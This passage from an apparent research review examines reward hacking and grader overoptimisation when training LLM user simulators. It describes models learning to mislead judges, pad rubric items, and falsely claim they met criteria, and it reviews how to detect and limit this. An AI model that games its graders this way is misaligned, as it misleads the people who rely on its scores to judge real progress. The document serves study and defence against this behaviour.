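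Larger graders had almost the same $\alpha$ but a smaller $\beta$. The table illustrates this with invented constants. Both graders have $\alpha = 1$, but $\beta$ is 0.40 for the weaker grader and 0.35 for the stronger one.

| Distance $d$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, weaker grader | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 1.70 | 1.35 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Gain, stronger grader | 1.00 | 1.51 | 2.06 | 2.24 | 2.18 | 1.94 | 1.56 |

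With the stronger grader, quality peaks higher and later, but it still falls afterwards. The two rows are almost identical early in training, so a short run would not show which grader is safer.

The size of the model being trained mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but each peaked at nearly the same distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold once models could actively manipulate a grader.

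### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits methods that learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not stop the decline with these methods, which suggests that length is only one of the features a model can exploit.

The original experiments did not establish how the peak depends on the grader's training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that the best achievable gain grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons the grader learned from. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41%. Its experiments, however, selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a model. The result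 is also more relevant to a trained discriminator than to the prompted graders behind most goal-completion rewards, which do not learn from such comparisons.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with language models as judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, and the training judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that had learned to predict its scores. Training against any judge that scored responses without first reasoning led to severe reward hacking. Larger judges generally delayed the hacking and allowed the gold judge's score to peak higher, as in 2022. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a checklist for each prompt raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 (out of 100) but did not prevent reward hacking.

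Models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring kept scoring higher with the gold judge too. When Liu and colleagues read the responses of one such model, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and was writing text that misled the judge. The same responses won about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark judged by a third model, GPT-4.1.

This matters for simulators because a test grader from a different model family is the usual safeguard against reward hacking. ARGUS, UserLM-2.0 and Turing-RL all use separate test graders for at least some of their results. A fall in the test grader's score is good evidence of hacking, but a rise doesn't rule it out, so someone still has to read the conversations. In this experiment the training judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning and may have picked up its blind spots, so the risk of missing hacking is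 probably lower when the two graders have less in common.

### How a 5% error rate becomes a 94% error rate

A grader that rarely errs on ordinary messages can misjudge nearly all the messages that training produces. Suppose a grader overrates 5% of a simulator's messages, all of which cram several requests together, and scores them above all the others. If training kept only the highest-scoring of eight messages, it would keep an overrated one with probability $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%. With 64 messages, the probability would be 96%.

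GRPO keeps the other messages, but its many small updates have a similar effect. Suppose 5% of the simulator's messages are overrated at first, and each update raises the odds of an overrated message by 10%. After 31 updates, half of the messages are overrated, and after 60 updates 94% are, even though the grader has not changed.

This only works if the grader's errors follow a pattern that the simulator can repeat. If the errors were random, a habit that earned undeserved credit once would be no more likely to earn it again. Gao and colleagues make the same distinction. When a grader's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high score still raises true quality, but by less than the score suggests. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. True quality therefore falls only if the grader makes some other kind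 of error, such as relying on a rule of thumb that works on ordinary responses but fails on extreme ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested a weaker and a stronger grader in experiments with medical and science checklists. On ordinary responses, the weaker grader wrongly credited 10% of medical items and 20% of science items. They then looked only at items for which the model being trained had gained credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. In medicine, the three reference models unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at the start and 65% later in training. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. The stronger grader wrongly credited about 5% of items on ordinary responses, and 15% to 28% of its new credits were wrong, with no upward trend.

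Some of the difference between ordinary and new credits would exist without any hacking, because real progress is rare over 25 steps. If the model meets 5% of the outstanding items and the grader wrongly credits 5% of the rest, nearly half of the new credits are wrong. The later rise could also be partly because the model had run out of real improvements. Still, a grader's accuracy on ordinary responses gives little idea of how much of the reported progress is real.

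That applies to the UGST grader too, because nobody has measured how often it was wrong about the tasks that simulators began getting credit for during training.

### Rubrics as lists of sub-goals

A rubric is a checklist for judging responses to one prompt, and a typical rubric reward is the weighted share of items that a model marks as met. The curves from these rewards closely resemble the older ones. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Qwen3-8B's answers to a separate set of questions. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In science, the score from Sonnet fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

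Yang and colleagues point out that harsher grading by Sonnet would not explain why its curve falls while the other rises, because a constant bias would only shift the whole curve up or down. The late responses also looked worse, with repeated headings and placeholder lists that satisfied the rubric's general items but added little content.

A better grader doesn't fix a rubric that mostly rewards responses for what they include, and goal-completion rewards probably share this weakness. In a sample of the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used, 90% of the weight was on items that reward a response for containing something, and under 9% was on items that require it to be correct or to leave something out. Training raised satisfaction of the first kind of item from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Even after training with the strong medical grader,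 judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78% of prompts.

The UGST results show a similar pattern. GRPO raised the scores for pursuing tasks and requirements but barely improved those for the profile and the policy. The reward weighted its five checks equally, so the imbalance in the rubrics can't fully explain this pattern.

### How soon a model finds a weakness

Real graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each response against the rubric. A second copy looked for one irrelevant feature, and the reward was

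$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, instruction following and medical questions, with four different biases on each. In six of the eight runs, the biased reward kept rising while the clean score fell or stalled.

The damage was sometimes larger than the gain from training. With no bias added to the grader, training raised the model's score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. When the grader favoured self-praise, the score ended at 36.1.

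The model discovered some biases hundreds of steps before others:

| Task | Feature the grader favoured | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Expressions of good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

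The odds ratio describes the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in responses that did the task well, and a ratio below 1 means the opposite. On both tasks, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher. When a feature tends to accompany good responses, training reinforces both, so the model produces the feature and receives the bonus more often. There were only six runs, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

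After discovery, a habit spread faster if the model could produce it easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format bias spread much more slowly.

For a user simulator, front-loading and long messages seem to be the easiest habits for training to discover. A message that mentions more of the goal often legitimately passes more checks, so these habits correlate with real progress from the start. That would fit the result from Gul and colleagues, whose simulator needed only 75 steps to learn that longer messages fooled a fixed discriminator. Nobody has calculated these odds ratios for a simulator, though doing so would require only the logs from the start of a training run.

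### Predicting the first exploit before training

A model can exploit a weakness only if it sometimes produces the kind of response that the grader wrongly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of undeserved rewards it should earn per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

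$N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat p$ is how often the starting model produces the pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

Suppose a simulator produces 256 responses per step and puts all its requests in one message in 4% of them. If the grader wrongly gives full credit to half of those messages, the exposure is 5.1 wrongly credited responses per step. Suppose the simulator also falsely claims to have already mentioned the jacket in 0.5% of responses, and the grader wrongly credits 90% of those claims. That exposure is only 1.2. The grader has a higher error rate on the second habit, but the first should become dominant sooner because it is wrongly rewarded more often.

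Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, with seven judges and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They chose 14 response patterns that contain no real work but that some judges accept, and mixed them into the model's fine-tuning data at different rates. The model exploited these patterns in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, whereas the pattern that fooled the judge most often came first in only 6. In those runs, exploitation began at a step roughly inversely proportional to the exposure.

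The judge's general accuracy did not predict whether it would be exploited. One judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the less accurate model it was built from (0.933) was exploited in one of three. Judges can also give flawed reasons for correct verdicts. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in about a quarter of the cases where it correctly picked the better of two responses.

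All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which follows from how GRPO computes advantages. When most responses in a group fail, one undeserved success scores far above the group's mean and gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem. Briefs with many sub-goals might create the same conditions for a simulator, although partial credit for some sub-goals should reduce the effect.

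The main limitation is that the researchers planted the patterns. The original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and in control runs without planted examples, no exploitation began within 300 steps. User simulators may be more prone to exploiting a grader because their likely exploits are habits they already have, such as writing long messages or listing several requests at once. Before training, researchers could sample a few thousand messages from the SFT model, sort them by habit, and have people check how often the grader gives each habit undeserved credit.

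### Remedies with measured support

Using a stronger grader and stopping training early have the best evidence as remedies for over-optimisation. In the medical experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the model trained with the weaker grader peaked at 0.293 on an outside benchmark at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the stronger grader reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. But a stronger grader has to be harder to exploit, which accuracy on ordinary responses doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues found that larger judges without reasoning only postponed the decline.

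Early stopping works if there is a trusted score for choosing when to stop. Sonnet cost Yang and colleagues twenty times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so it was too expensive to use as the reward, but they could afford to score the model with it every 20 steps. Keeping the checkpoint from step 240 would have avoided the whole decline in the medical run. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to choose when to stop, and the resulting model did better than one trained with a KL penalty.

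Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without it. When this gap stopped shrinking, training had usually stopped helping. The signal came within 100 steps of the true peak in all four runs. It might work for UserLM-2.0, whose simulator doesn't see its list of sub-goals. It would be less useful where the full brief is already in the prompt, as in UGST.

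Training logs can also help detect hacking. An AI agent that Wang, Hao and colleagues built to read them located the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average, without access to the clean score. Two simpler monitors, which checked each step separately, missed three of the six cases.

The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty acted like early stopping and gave no better quality at the same distance from the starting model, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues found that a penalty did not prevent reward hacking. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a KL penalty did prevent excessive hacking on school mathematics with a small judge.

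Updating the grader during training looks promising, but fewer experiments have measured it. The fitted curve implies that if $k$ successive graders each cover an equal part of the distance, the gain rises by $\beta d \ln k$. For the weaker grader in the table, using four graders in turn would raise the predicted gain at a distance of 12 from 0.07 to 6.7. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and it assumes that each new grader works as well as the first.

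Measured gains are more modest. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a clinical counselling model and added a penalty whenever a new exploit appeared. Quality peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, compared with 3.69 and 3.37 without the penalties, and the result held with two other judges. UserLM-2.0's retrained discriminator also supports this approach. But patching one weakness may achieve little. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had dominated a run, another took over after a delay of only 10 to 20 steps.

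Correcting the grader's instructions can at least show how much of a score is undeserved. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), responses increasingly included false claims that they satisfied the rubric. Regrading the responses with instructions to ignore such claims cut the average score from 0.83 to 0.42.

Yang and colleagues instead kept the grader unchanged and randomly dropped 30% to 50% of the rubric's items from the reward at each step, using the same selection for every response in a group. As a result, no shortcut was rewarded every time. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training was 57.4% with half the items dropped and 50.4% with none dropped. The peak scores differed much less, so most of the benefit came from a slower decline after the peak, and early stopping would also have avoided that decline. The method always keeps at least three items, so it would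 have little or nothing to drop for a brief with only three or four sub-goals.

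## Whether the training carries over to unseen domains and agents

A simulator that has learned to follow its brief should keep doing so when the brief is about flights instead of headphones, and whichever agent it talks to. If it has only learned the peculiarities of its training data, its scores should fall when the data change. Several teams have run tests that bear on this, but each test changed different things:

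| Simulator | Test set | New in the test | Same as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGST | Airline, 50 goals | Subject area | Style of brief, almost certainly the grader |
| ARGUS | Airline, 50 goals | Subject area, grading model | Style of brief, much of the rubric |
| Turing-RL | MS-TOD, 100 users | Users, dataset, type of conversation, grading model | Rubric |
| UserLM-2.0 | WildChat, 2,000 goals | Goals, coverage grader, detectors | Dataset, agent |

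Airline is the flight-booking part of the *τ-Bench* family of benchmarks. MS-TOD contains task-oriented conversations spread over several sessions per user.

### From shopping to flights

Mehri and colleagues trained their simulators on briefs from Retail and MultiWOZ and kept Airline for testing. The table shows the average percentage of sub-goals whose final status was successful on Airline, and on Retail for comparison.

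| Domain and model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.7 | 89.7 | 91.5 |
| Airline, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| Retail, Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.0 | 79.7 | 83.2 |
| Retail, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 83.9 | 85.7 |

Training raised the average by 8.8 points for Qwen and 9.4 for Llama on Airline, compared with 1.2 and 2.9 on Retail. Both small models ended slightly above Llama-3.3-70B (90.6%), the larger model whose conversations they had imitated.

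On Airline, most of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which added 7.0 points for Qwen and 5.6 for Llama. GRPO added another 1.8 and 3.8 points, respectively. On Retail, GRPO added 3.5 points for Qwen and 1.8 for Llama, so its average contribution was nearly the same in both domains. The overall gains differed because of SFT, which lowered Qwen's average on Retail.

Training surprisingly helped more on Airline, the domain it left out, partly because Airline had more room for improvement in some categories. The untrained models respected 92% and 96% of preferences on Retail, but only 86% and 81% on Airline. Preferences and policy rules together account for two-thirds of Qwen's gain on Airline and four-fifths of Llama's.

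Those are also the smallest categories. The published percentages are consistent with totals of 42 preferences and 61 policy rules across the 50 Airline goals. If those totals are right, Llama went from 34 respected preferences to 41. The average gives every category equal weight, so those seven preferences account for about a third of Llama's total gain. With GRPO, Qwen gained five policy rules, two preferences and one task, but lost four profile facts.

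If we treat each sub-goal as an independent yes-or-no outcome, the difference between two Airline averages has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The total gains of around nine points are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the part contributed by GRPO could be. The Policy category contributed most to both models' gains, and it is also where people agreed with the grader least often (72.7%).

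Airline also closely resembles the training data. Its briefs have the same format as Retail's, and changing a flight, adding a bag and refusing a travel voucher is much the same task as returning headphones, exchanging a jacket and refusing store credit. The training data also included some travel, since MultiWOZ has train bookings. Training on Retail alone and testing on MultiWOZ would have been a harder test, but Mehri and colleagues trained on both.

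### Better behaviour without more completed tasks

Zheng and colleagues also trained on Retail and MultiWOZ and held out Airline. The table gives their results for simulators built on Qwen3-8B, including their own version of UGST. The Behaviour column shows the Composite Behavioral Score (CBS), and both columns are percentages.

| Simulator | Behaviour | Agent's task success |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 59.8 | 40.4 |
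| Untrained, ARGUS prompt and stack | 69.0 | 42.4 |
| Plain SFT | 68.5 | 35.6 |
| UGST-SFT | 57.7 | 38.2 |
| UGST-RL | 66.5 | 39.6 |
| ARGUS-SFT | 75.9 | 32.0 |
| ARGUS-RL | 80.7 | 37.2 |

The behaviour scores support the claim that the training carries over. Reinforcement learning added 4.8 points to ARGUS on Airline, compared with 2.5 on each of the training domains. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, it added 7.6 points on Airline, again more than on Retail or MultiWOZ.

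However, training accounts for only part of ARGUS-RL's 20.9-point lead over the ordinary prompt. The stack and its prompts supplied 9.2 of those points before any training. GPT-5.1 also sorts each new brief into tasks and conditions before the conversation starts, so ARGUS-RL still relies on a large model in the unseen domain.

The evidence for UGST is mixed. Reinforcement learning raised its behaviour score by 8.8 points with the 8-billion-parameter model but by only 0.6 with the smaller one. UGST-RL still scored below plain SFT at both sizes, by 2.0 and 1.5 points.

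Task success is harder to interpret. The agent completed 37.2% of tasks with ARGUS-RL playing the customer and 40.4% with the untrained simulator. Each of the 50 tasks ran five times, so the difference is eight conversations out of 250 and could easily be due to chance.

The results for prompted simulators suggest that there is another cause as well. Zheng and colleagues tried ARGUS with six untrained models. With all six, it had the best behaviour score on both Retail and Airline, but the highest task success only on Retail. The six comparisons share the same tasks and agent, so they aren't independent evidence. Still, the pattern appears without training, so reinforcement learning is unlikely to have caused it.

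A more faithful customer may make the Airline tasks harder by avoiding the shortcuts behind illusory successes. The published breakdown of those successes covers only Retail and MultiWOZ, so nobody has confirmed this for Airline. Alternatively, the agent's ability may limit task success. On the hardest quarter of Retail tasks, ARGUS improved behaviour by 10.3 points over the ordinary prompt but task success by only 2.8.

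To decide whether 37.2% is better than 40.4%, we would need to know how often the same agent succeeds with real customers on these tasks. A simulator that brings task success closer to that rate is an improvement, even if it lowers task success.

The behaviour scores on Airline also have less support than those elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues checked the test grader against hand-labelled conversations from Retail and MultiWOZ, and compared it with a second judge on Retail. If the grader misjudges airline rules more often than retail rules, those checks would not have detected it. They had another unseen domain, Telecom, where the simulated customer has to use tools, but they tested only prompted simulators there.

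### From open-ended chat to task-oriented conversations

In a test that changed more conditions at once, Wang and colleagues had the simulators they had trained on open-ended chat write replies for the first 100 users in MS-TOD. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each reply from 1 to 7 for human-likeness and from 0 to 1 for similarity to what the user wrote.

| Simulator | Human-likeness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
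| SFT | 3.265 | 0.179 |
| Sim-RL | 3.645 | 0.313 |
| Turing-RL | 3.857 | 0.319 |

Both kinds of reinforcement learning improved on SFT, so some of what the models learned from it is useful outside chat. Turing-RL's score fell from about 4.3 on chat to below 4 on this test, where 4 means a tie. Its lead over Sim-RL is small, and Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for this test. The comparison doesn't include an untrained model, so the results don't show whether SFT itself carried over.

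Similarity was much higher than on chat, where Turing-RL reached only about 0.05. The difference probably comes more from the conversations than from the simulator. There are far fewer plausible replies when an agent asks which day the customer wants to travel than when a chatbot has just explained the water cycle.

This test provides little evidence of how well the simulators follow a brief, because they had no assigned goal and MS-TOD has no established measure of whether a simulated user pursued the right task. Each simulator also continued a recorded conversation, so it could not drift from the task over several turns of its own.

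In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator with GRPO on the tasks from *OdysSim* and on customer-support scenarios that called for realistic behaviour, such as shifting requirements or unhelpful answers. When tested on other benchmarks, it beat Claude Opus 5, the strongest competing model, by 13.4 points in behavioural fidelity on RealUserSim and by 3.6 points in Turing distance on SimulatorArena. The different scoring methods make it less likely that the simulator had only learned to satisfy one grader. But it was also trained to imitate real users and their self-reported thoughts, so its lead does not show how much the rewards contributed.

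### The agent as the simulator's memory

Even in a familiar domain, a simulator's score can depend heavily on the agent. Teja and colleagues measured this with their 500 booking workflows. A typical brief had about 929 words, and completing a workflow took 11 to 38 steps. A script determined which bookings succeeded, and a workflow counted as complete only if every request came in the prescribed order with the right details.

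The simulator was an untrained Qwen3-235B throughout. The agent's underlying model also stayed the same, and only the style of its replies changed. The table shows the percentage of workflows completed with an ordinary prompt and with ReUST, the record-keeping prompt that Teja and colleagues designed.

| What the agent's reply contains | Ordinary prompt | ReUST |
|---|---|---|
| Which task succeeded or failed | 62.8 | 96.0 |
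| Only success or failure | 72.6 | 93.2 |
| Every value tried so far | 82.0 | 90.6 |
| Details of the latest attempt, plus unrequested alternatives after a failure | 90.0 | 93.4 |
| Details of the latest attempt | 92.8 | 94.2 |

Suppose the brief lists five car models to try for a taxi. If the agent replies only that the booking failed, the simulator has to work out from its own messages which models are left. In one published example, the simulator gave up after three and moved on to the restaurant. When the agent instead named the model that had just failed, the simulator went on to the fourth, which was available. Of the workflows that failed with the agent's least helpful style, 82.8% succeeded when the agent repeated the details.

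A goal-completion score includes the effect of this help, so it overstates how well the simulator would remember its brief with a less talkative agent. A model that checked the assistant's tool calls found errors in fewer than 0.4% of them, so the assistant's mistakes explain almost none of the difference.

Long briefs magnify the effect. If every workflow had 20 steps and errors were independent, completion rates of 62.8% and 92.8% would mean per-step error rates of about 2.3% and 0.4%. Over five steps, the same error rates would give completion rates of 89% and 98%. The distortion should be smaller for a customer with two or three errands, and smaller still when partial completion earns credit, as in UGST.

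Comparing results from different papers can reverse the ranking of two simulators if the papers used different agents. ReUST did better than the ordinary prompt with every style of agent. But if one paper tested ReUST with the agent that listed every value, and another tested the ordinary prompt with the agent that repeated the latest attempt, ReUST would score 90.6% and the ordinary prompt 92.8%. Correcting for this afterwards would be difficult because more information from the agent did not always help. The agent that listed every value led to a lower score than the one that repeated only the latest attempt.

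Keeping a record reduced the standard deviation across the five styles from 12.4 points to 2.0. This is encouraging for ARGUS and perhaps for UGST, whose simulators write out their progress before each message. However, Teja and colleagues tested only prompted simulators, and training could make a simulator more dependent on the agent it trains with. If that agent always repeats the order details, the simulator can earn a high reward without learning to remember them.

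UserLM-2.0 may have this problem because Gul and colleagues used the same agent model, Qwen3.5-9B, for training and testing. They recommend exposing simulators to stronger, weaker and less consistent agents, but have not yet done so. They also compare the simulated users with real users from WildChat, who were talking to ChatGPT. A real user might repeat a request because ChatGPT misunderstood it, but the simulated user has to match that behaviour while talking to Qwen.

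In *TRACER*, Chen and colleagues put even more weight on consistency. Their simulated customers talked to a deployed assistant that followed a standard procedure. They chose this assistant partly because its replies varied little, which makes the results easier to reproduce but makes it harder to know whether they would hold with another assistant.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) offers a useful test design, though it tests trained assistants instead of trained simulators. It pairs the assistants with simulators that were not used in their training, to separate real improvement from exploitation of one simulator's quirks. It compares assistants only when they face the same simulator, because some simulators lead to higher scores than others. The equivalent test for a trained simulator would use several unfamiliar agents and compare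 simulators separately for each agent.

### Transfer of grader-pleasing habits

The experiments give fairly good evidence that trained simulators can handle a new subject area when the briefs keep a familiar format. Turing-RL adds some evidence that human-like replies carry over to new users and a different type of conversation. No one has tested whether goal-following carries over to briefs with a different structure, or whether any of these trained simulators transfers across a controlled range of agents.

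A simulator can score well in a new domain and still be reward hacking, because the grader's weakness may not depend on the domain. For example, a simulator that has learned to earn credit by merely mentioning its tasks might say "I'll also need to sort out the jacket" and never return to it. In the airline domain, it would earn the same undeserved credit by saying "I'll also need to sort out my bag."

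An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. If a simulator pursues 80% of its sub-goals and the grader wrongly credits 10% of the rest, the measured score is 82%. If training changes only the wording of the simulator's messages, and the grader now wrongly credits 60% of the neglected sub-goals, the score rises to 92%. That rise is about as large as UGST's on Airline, even though the simulator pursues no more of its sub-goals than before.

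Reward hacking cannot directly explain most of UGST's gain, which came from SFT before any reward was used. But SFT wasn't completely independent of the grader. The larger model that wrote the examples saw the grader's record of progress before each message, so it could have stopped pursuing a task once the grader marked it as attempted. The small models would then have learned to stop at the same point.

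The ARGUS results on Airline are more convincing than UGST's original results because a different model graded the test, although the grading rubric overlapped with the one used in training.

An exploit can also carry over to unseen goals. The simulator that Gul and colleagues trained against a fixed discriminator kept its exploit on 2,000 new goals. Its coverage and the old discriminator's output alone would have suggested excellent transfer, and they needed new detectors to reveal the exploit.

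## What a flawed simulator does to the agents tested and trained with it

Developers use a user simulator to decide which agent to release, or to train an agent that will later serve real customers. The simulator's flaws matter when they change which agent developers release or what an agent learns, and they can make an agent look better or worse than it is.

### Success with simulated and real customers

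The largest comparison with people is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In it, 451 participants played the customer in all 165 retail and airline tasks of *τ-Bench*, with an agent running on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people each covered every task once, and 31 simulators then played the same customers with the same agent. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models used as simulators than with people.

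Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode". In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant typed fragments such as a name and a postcode, didn't know which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were also less polite and changed their approach less often when something went wrong.

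By contrast, the agent did worse with the study's four models fine-tuned to behave like users or people than with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. UserLM-8B, for instance, sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. A simulator could therefore produce the same success rate as real people by accident, if its excessive cooperation helped the agent as much as its failure to follow instructions hurt it.

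None of the 31 simulators had been trained on a goal-completion reward. Phan and colleagues later tested MIMESIS and other purpose-built simulators on the same benchmark with a GPT-5.5 agent. The agent's success rates with these simulators were within 10.3 points of the human rate, while with three leading general-purpose models they were between 82.4% and 84.4%. But the human rate, 63.6%, and the other human reference values match the earlier study's, so Phan and colleagues probably reused conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.5 is the better agent, it would have done better with people too, and the general-purpose simulators would be less misleading than they seem.

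An average can also hide larger errors on individual tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o as both agent and customer five times on each retail task. They picked 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five, and had people in four countries play the customers. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, less than five points below the simulated average, which was 50% because of how the tasks were picked. But the agent succeeded with these participants 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. Ignoring direction, the gap averaged 15.1 points across difficulty levels.

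Some of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from the selection method, because a task with no successes in five attempts isn't necessarily impossible. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a sixth attempt at such a task would succeed about 14% of the time, even with the same simulator. That would account for nearly half of the 30.8 points. The selection method would explain little of the gap on the moderate tasks, where the expected rate would be 57% and people reached 39%.

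Groups of people also differ from each other. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found a similar calibration error of 8.1 points between their groups of participants. GPT-4o's error as a simulator was only slightly higher, at 9.6 points, while the worst simulator in their main comparison reached 22.

In the American part of the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results differed from the human results by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A single simulated success rate doesn't show this difference between groups. The simulated rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

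### Who caused the failures

The human success rate is also an imperfect standard, because the participants were following a brief too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. In the conversations with people, the user alone was at fault in 62.2% of failures and the agent alone in 24.5%. With simulated users, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%.

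Some of the participants' mistakes are ones that real customers would also make, such as misunderstanding a question or giving incomplete details. Others come from role-play, since someone who has actually bought headphones and a jacket is unlikely to forget which one they wanted to return. A simulator trained to follow its brief should make fewer role-play mistakes than a paid participant, which would legitimately raise the agent's success rate. But if the extra successes were illusory, like those in the ARGUS tests, the higher rate would be misleading.

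Zhou, Sun and colleagues filtered out careless role-play by keeping only conversations where a model rated the participant's performance as good enough. This filter makes their human rate a fairer comparison for a simulator that follows its instructions, but it may also have removed some realistic confusion.

The definition of success also matters. *τ-Bench* automatically checks the database and the agent's answers. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The participants were probably right in some cases, because a task can have more than one acceptable solution. But they couldn't see the database, so an agent could have convinced them by falsely saying it had issued a refund.

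Telling the simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, it then put 38% of its words in the first two messages, down from 43% and closer to the 32% for people. But its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

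### Ten planted defects

A developer who can't afford hundreds of participants has to rely on automatic tests of the simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced bad behaviour to check whether such tests detect it. They started from real sessions in which people worked with agents on web apps, games, designs and similar projects. GPT-5.6 Terra used a profile of each user's goal, constraints, preferences and style to replay the user's part with a new agent, then replayed the same session with one defect added.

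Two of the ten defects distorted comparisons between agents, because the simulated user either favoured one agent or stayed dissatisfied however good the work was. Three changed the simulated user's general behaviour, making it approve broken work, stop too early, or front-load. The other five made it unfaithful to the person it represented, by pursuing a different goal, dropping constraints, changing writing style, switching language, or diagnosing the agent's programming errors for it.

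Zhou, Hsu and colleagues counted a defect as detected if at least one measure in a suite scored the defective replays reliably lower than the matching normal ones. The suites adapted from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten defects, and the suite adapted from VISTA detected five. The behavioural index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. No existing suite detected favouritism towards one agent, although the favouritism changed the agents' scores and ranks.

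The counting rule favours suites with many measures. The Sim2Real index is a single number for a whole population of conversations, so it had only one chance to detect each defect. It averages many features, including how much the user says at the start, so a change in one of them can be hidden by the rest.

Three of the defects resemble exploits that goal-completion rewards could encourage. The table shows how well the best measure in each suite separated normal groups of replays from groups in which every replay had the defect. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A value below 0.5 means the defective groups tended to score higher on the measure than the normal ones.

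| Suite | Front-loading | Approving broken work | Stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
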